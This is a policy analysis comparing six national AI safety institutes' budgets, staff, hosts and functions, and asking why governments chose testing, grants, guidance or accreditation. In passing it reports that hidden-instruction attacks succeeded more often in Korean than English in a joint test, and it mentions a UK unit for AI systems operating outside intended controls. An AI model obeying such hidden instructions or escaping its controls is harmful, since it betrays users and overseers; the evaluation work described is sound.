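### Could the network replace national testing?

The best argument for specialisation is that it saves effort. Experts spent five months on Zero Energy, and ten countries gain little by each building their own version when they all face the same few frontier models. South Korea's six technical evaluators could not cover hacking, biology and persuasion, but they can find faults that British testers would miss. Where a model's answers in Korean and English differed, hidden instructions succeeded 98 times in Korean only and 29 times in English only. Chatham House's *Can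 the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that the UK should help.

But the joint tests avoided the hardest part of such an arrangement, which is getting access to unreleased models. Any institute can download an open-weight model and check another's results without asking the developer. The closed model in the agent test was presumably one that anyone could pay to use. Testing an unreleased model would require the developer's consent and, as the UK learned in September, perhaps Washington's. A smaller country that relied on British tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 that month would have had no results. The White House soon changed its mind, but the smaller country would have had no part in the negotiations.

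Specialisation would also make errors harder to find. The teams in the pilot discovered the problem with Singapore's mathematics score only because three institutes had run the same test. If Singapore alone had tested mathematics for the network, the other institutes would probably have accepted its score of 89.9%. Shared code carries a similar risk, since a fault in the American version of Cybench would have affected all three institutes that used it.

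Members could sensibly share the expensive work of building tests while each keeps a few people who can rerun them. Repeating a test is often cheap, as Japan's work on the GLM models showed. Such a team could check an ally's findings on public models and add tests in its own language.

A country without its own access to unreleased models would still depend on what its allies chose to share. The network's reports on languages and agents do not link scores to named models, so they would not help a minister decide about a particular product. Britain and Canada plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, but six of the network's ten members, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, do not belong to that alliance.

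## Why governments chose different functions

Governments may have chosen different functions because of their budgets, the presence of AI developers at home, the institutions they already had, or their national strategies. South Korea's six evaluators are too few to do the UK institute's work, but a shortage of staff does not explain why Canada pays professors or why Singapore accredits private firms.

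### Budgets, staff and developers in six countries

| Country | Latest annual budget | Staff | Host | Domestic developers of large models | Core function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £60m (US$80m), plus part of a new £120m | Over 100 technical staff, and about 200 in all by a Japanese estimate | Cabinet Office | Google DeepMind, based in London but American-owned | In-house testing |
| US | US$10m | 34, by a Korean newspaper's count | NIST | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Meta | In-house testing |
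| Canada | C$10m (US$7m), plus part of a new C$50m | No clear public figure | Industry ministry | Cohere | Research funding |
| Singapore | No clear public figure. Set-up grant of S$50m (US$37m) in 2022 | No clear public figure | IMDA for private testing, Nanyang Technological University for the institute | AI Singapore, a public research programme | Methods and private testing |
| Japan | Not disclosed | About 30, including part-timers | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | NTT, Preferred Networks | Methods and tools |
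| South Korea | No clear public figure | 6 technical evaluators | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Naver, LG | Evaluation methods |

The British figure comes from a spending plan that DSIT (2025) published when it was the institute's parent ministry. The plan allotted £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) but did not say over how many years. If the government spreads it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, or about $134 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

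A new prime minister dissolved the institute's parent ministry, DSIT, in July 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*.

CFG records Singapore's S$50 million as a set-up grant for the Digital Trust Centre, from which the country created its AI Safety Institute. Because the grant is not an annual budget, it does not show what IMDA spends on private testing. Japan's figure has been missing since at least June 2024, when OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, an overview by an economic policy think tank, listed the country's funding as "not disclosed".

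Budgets also exclude resources a body can use from elsewhere in government. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, while the US centre gets specialists from other agencies. The real difference in resources between the two could therefore be larger or smaller than eight to one.

### The reasons governments gave

Only the UK government gave a founding reason that leads directly to in-house testing. The institute's 2023 founding paper cited the need for independence from the companies and the secret knowledge that only governments hold. Together, these arguments support employing testers in government. When the institute changed its name in February 2025, Peter Kyle added an economic reason in his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, arguing that the government's plans for growth through AI would fail "unless we can mitigate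 the risks that AI presents".

The US government started with a different purpose, which was to "facilitate the development of standards for safety, security, and testing of AI models", as quoted by OMFIF. The government also wanted testing environments for researchers and standards for authenticating AI-generated content. This would have produced a body that helps others to test, much like Japan's. The centre became best known for national security testing only later.

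Canadian officials explained their government's reasons in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note*, which contains suggested answers for the AI minister. They wrote that the institute was meant to "advance scientific understanding of the risks" from the most advanced systems and to provide tools against them, using Canada's research community. The note dates from at least ten months after the launch, so officials may have fitted the reason to work already under way. OMFIF's account of the April 2024 announcement mentions an earlier motive, Canada's hope of becoming a leader in AI development.

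OMFIF lists the first tasks of Japan's institute as safety standards, research across government departments and partnerships with other countries. These are a coordinator's tasks, but the list does not explain why Japan wanted a coordinator rather than a testing laboratory. The same problem arises with South Korea, whose AI Basic Act lists its institute's tasks but took effect more than a year after the institute opened.

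Singapore began before the others, and IMDA's release of AI Verify in 2022 suggests that it saw companies as the main users. CFG, an outside observer, says Singapore's safety centre has to balance safety against innovation and AI adoption. Officials gave a clearer reason only with the later accreditation scheme, when they said that buyers had trouble choosing a tester.

These statements explain what each government wanted to do, but not why it passed over the other functions. Those reasons mostly have to be inferred.

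### Budget size

Budgets only partly explain which bodies test frontier models. Testing costs more than writing guidance, and the UK body, which has the largest known budget, has published the widest range of tests. But the US body also tests frontier models, with about an eighth of the UK's budget.

Canada fits this explanation even less well, because it chose a different function from the US centre on a similar budget. Its first C$50 million comes to roughly US$7 million a year, not far below the US centre's allocation, and it committed more than half of the money to outside researchers.

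Money probably has more effect on how much a body can test. Based on the table, the UK institute has up to $800,000 a year for each technical employee, and the US centre has about $290,000 for each of its 34 staff. This comparison is rough, because the British budget also pays for grants and non-technical staff, and the two counts may cover different jobs. But it is consistent with the UK institute building many of its own tests and the US centre borrowing much of what it uses.

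The order of events in Britain gives some support to the budget explanation. The AI taskforce had its £100 million months before the testing institute existed, so the money was available when ministers chose the function. Elsewhere, a government may have chosen the work first and set the budget to match, in which case a small budget would be a result of choosing grants or guidance rather than the reason for that choice.

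### AI developers at home

A government might also test frontier models because the companies that make them are nearby and subject to its laws. This explanation fits the US well but the UK less well, since the UK built the largest testing team even though the one frontier developer based there belongs to an American company. An AP story carried by ABC News in November describes Britain as "far less celebrated for its frontier technologies" than the US.

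Japan and South Korea also count against this explanation. Both have companies that train large language models, but neither government built a large testing team. These companies' models are behind the frontier, which may reduce the need for tests, but excluding both countries for that reason leaves the US as the only country that fits the explanation.

Britain, Canada, Singapore, Japan and South Korea depend equally on foreign frontier models, but only Britain started with a large testing team. The opposite argument, that a country without its own frontier developers has more reason to check the foreign models it relies on, would therefore explain Britain's choice but not those of the other four.

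Having a domestic industry makes a clearer difference to access. The September dispute showed that the White House has influence over American companies that the British government lacks. But foreign companies can have their own reasons to cooperate. CFG reports that some developers said they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work, although this evidence is anecdotal and dates from 2024. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would supply up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory.

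Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Britain's position is even an advantage, because an institute from neither AI superpower can act as an honest broker on technical questions. This may help the institute with other governments, but it did not protect its access in September.

### Institutions already in place

Most of the six governments placed the new work in or beside an existing organisation, whose experience seems to have shaped what the work became. Canada could start quickly with grants because CIFAR already ran research programmes, and Singapore's IMDA already had the AI Verify testing framework. Japan's institute, which sits inside IPA and answers to many ministries, was better suited to writing agreed guidance than to running urgent or secret tests.

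The US centre is part of NIST, whose long experience of measurement shows in the centre's attention to statistics and test design. South Korea placed its institute in a state-funded research laboratory, where work on evaluation methods fits easily. But the choice of host can't explain why the Korean institute has so few evaluators.

The Canadian government itself gave this explanation, writing in the *Question Period Note* that the institute's model was meant to "leverage existing resources and partnerships".

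A government can more easily choose a function that suits an organisation it already has, but Britain, the main exception, chose a different one. For 2026–27, DSIT allotted £131 million to the National Measurement System, the laboratories that maintain the country's measurement standards, and £9.2 billion to UK Research and Innovation, its main research funder. The government could have developed test methods through those laboratories, as the US does through NIST, or awarded grants through UK Research and Innovation, as Canada does through CIFAR. Instead, it built a new institute and made testing its main job.

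Governments that use an existing organisation still have some choice. NIST both writes voluntary guidance and tests frontier models. Canada could have relied mainly on the NRC, whose scientists already knew how to build benchmarks, but it gave CIFAR the larger part of the money. Governments may also pick a host because they already want a particular function, in which case the host explains very little. This objection is weakest for Singapore, where IMDA was working on AI testing tools before any country had an AI safety institute.

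CFG found that institutes built from scratch seemed to start work faster. The UK institute, for example, published its first progress report 81 days after its founding. Singapore reused an existing centre but still red-teamed a frontier model by 2024, so its later focus on private testing looks like a choice rather than an inability to test models.

### National strategy

National strategy is the easiest explanation to misuse, because an observer can infer a country's aims from what its institute does and then present those aims as the cause. The country's other spending and earlier statements are better evidence of its aims.

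Britain's other spending suggests that security is a real priority. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the October 2026 budget provided more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. Besides the institute's £120 million, this included £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. These decisions came three years after the government founded the institute, so they may partly reflect what its tests had found. The founding paper's argument about secret knowledge is better evidence that security mattered from the start.

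In the US, OMFIF's 2024 account lists national security, public safety and individual rights among the institute's concerns, and describes work on detecting and watermarking AI-generated content. The narrower focus on cyberattacks and weapons came later. Strategy therefore helps explain the centre's current work more than its origins.

Singapore fits the strategy explanation well. Its accreditation criteria include a commitment to doing business in the country, and its planned subsidies require the testing to take place there. A government interested only in safe applications would care less about where testers worked. These rules make sense if Singapore also wants a testing industry that can sell its services abroad.

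Canada's strategy has long emphasised research and its commercial use, which fits its choice of grants. But the *Question Period Note* also cites the Bletchley summit's warnings about disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and bioweapons. Canadian and British officials named many of the same dangers but funded different work, so the risks a government fears do not reliably predict the function it chooses.

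The British and Canadian governments also make similar economic arguments. HM Treasury says that protecting infrastructure and public services will encourage businesses to adopt AI, and Canadian officials say that safety research builds the public trust that adoption depends on. Because both governments make this argument, it does not explain why Britain hired testers while Canada funded professors.

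In Britain, Rishi Sunak may have mattered more than any long-term strategy. CFG credits his strong support with allowing the institute to work so quickly, and he had himself argued for testing by the state. But his successors kept the institute and its main function, so his influence can explain how it began better than it can explain the following three years.

### How the functions have moved

If lasting national differences determined the functions, these should have stayed much the same. Several have changed within two or three years.

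In June 2026, Canada promised its institute money for evaluations. The new function came with new funding, which gives some support to the budget explanation. If both C$50 million grants run for five years, the institute will have C$20 million (about US$14 million) a year while they overlap, more than the US centre receives. But the NRC's benchmark projects and the institute's part in the joint tests show that Canada was interested in testing before it promised the new money.

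The UK institute is moving towards best practice even though it has more money than before. The Treasury expects part of the institute's work to be "developing technical standards", and the Cabinet Office has promised support for AI verification, which checks companies' claims about how they developed and tested their systems. The institute attributes the move to risks now appearing earlier in development, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress the uncertainty of early access, but neither reason has much to do with the size of the budget.

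Singapore's move to accreditation is a smaller change, because IMDA still leaves the testing to others. It also suits IMDA's role in promoting industry.

Japan has moved further. Its institute started with guides and has now published its own tests of Chinese models, and the cabinet wants to double the institute's staff. Bodies that began with grants or guidance are adding tests, while the largest tester is adding guidance. Existing institutions seem to better explain the functions Canada, Singapore and Japan started with than the ones they are adding now.

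### What six cases can prove

Six countries are too few to distinguish between four explanations, especially when only three of the countries have usable annual budget figures. The cases are also not independent, because the governments meet in the same network and learn from one another. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the UK often helped other countries set up their bodies.

A perfect match could also arise by chance. Two of the six bodies mainly test models themselves. If an irrelevant factor picked out two of the six countries at random, it would pick the UK and the US one time in 15. With four such factors, each independent of the others, the chance of at least one perfect match is:

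**1 − (14 ÷ 15)^4 ≈ 24%**

A security strategy comes closest to matching a particular function, but only if one ignores the Canadian government's warnings about the same dangers and the American institute's early work on standards.

Future decisions could provide better evidence than another comparison of the same six founding choices. Each explanation would lose much of its force in the following case:

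| Explanation | Case that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Budget size | Canada's institute gets C$20 million a year and still does no frontier testing of its own |
| Developers at home | A Japanese or South Korean company reaches the frontier, and its government leaves the testing to allies |
| Existing institutions | Canada builds a new testing body and gives the NRC no part in it |
| National strategy | Singapore begins testing unreleased frontier models itself while its strategy still centres on trade and adoption |

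Canada could provide the first of these answers fairly soon by publishing how much of the new money goes to evaluations, who runs them and which models they test.
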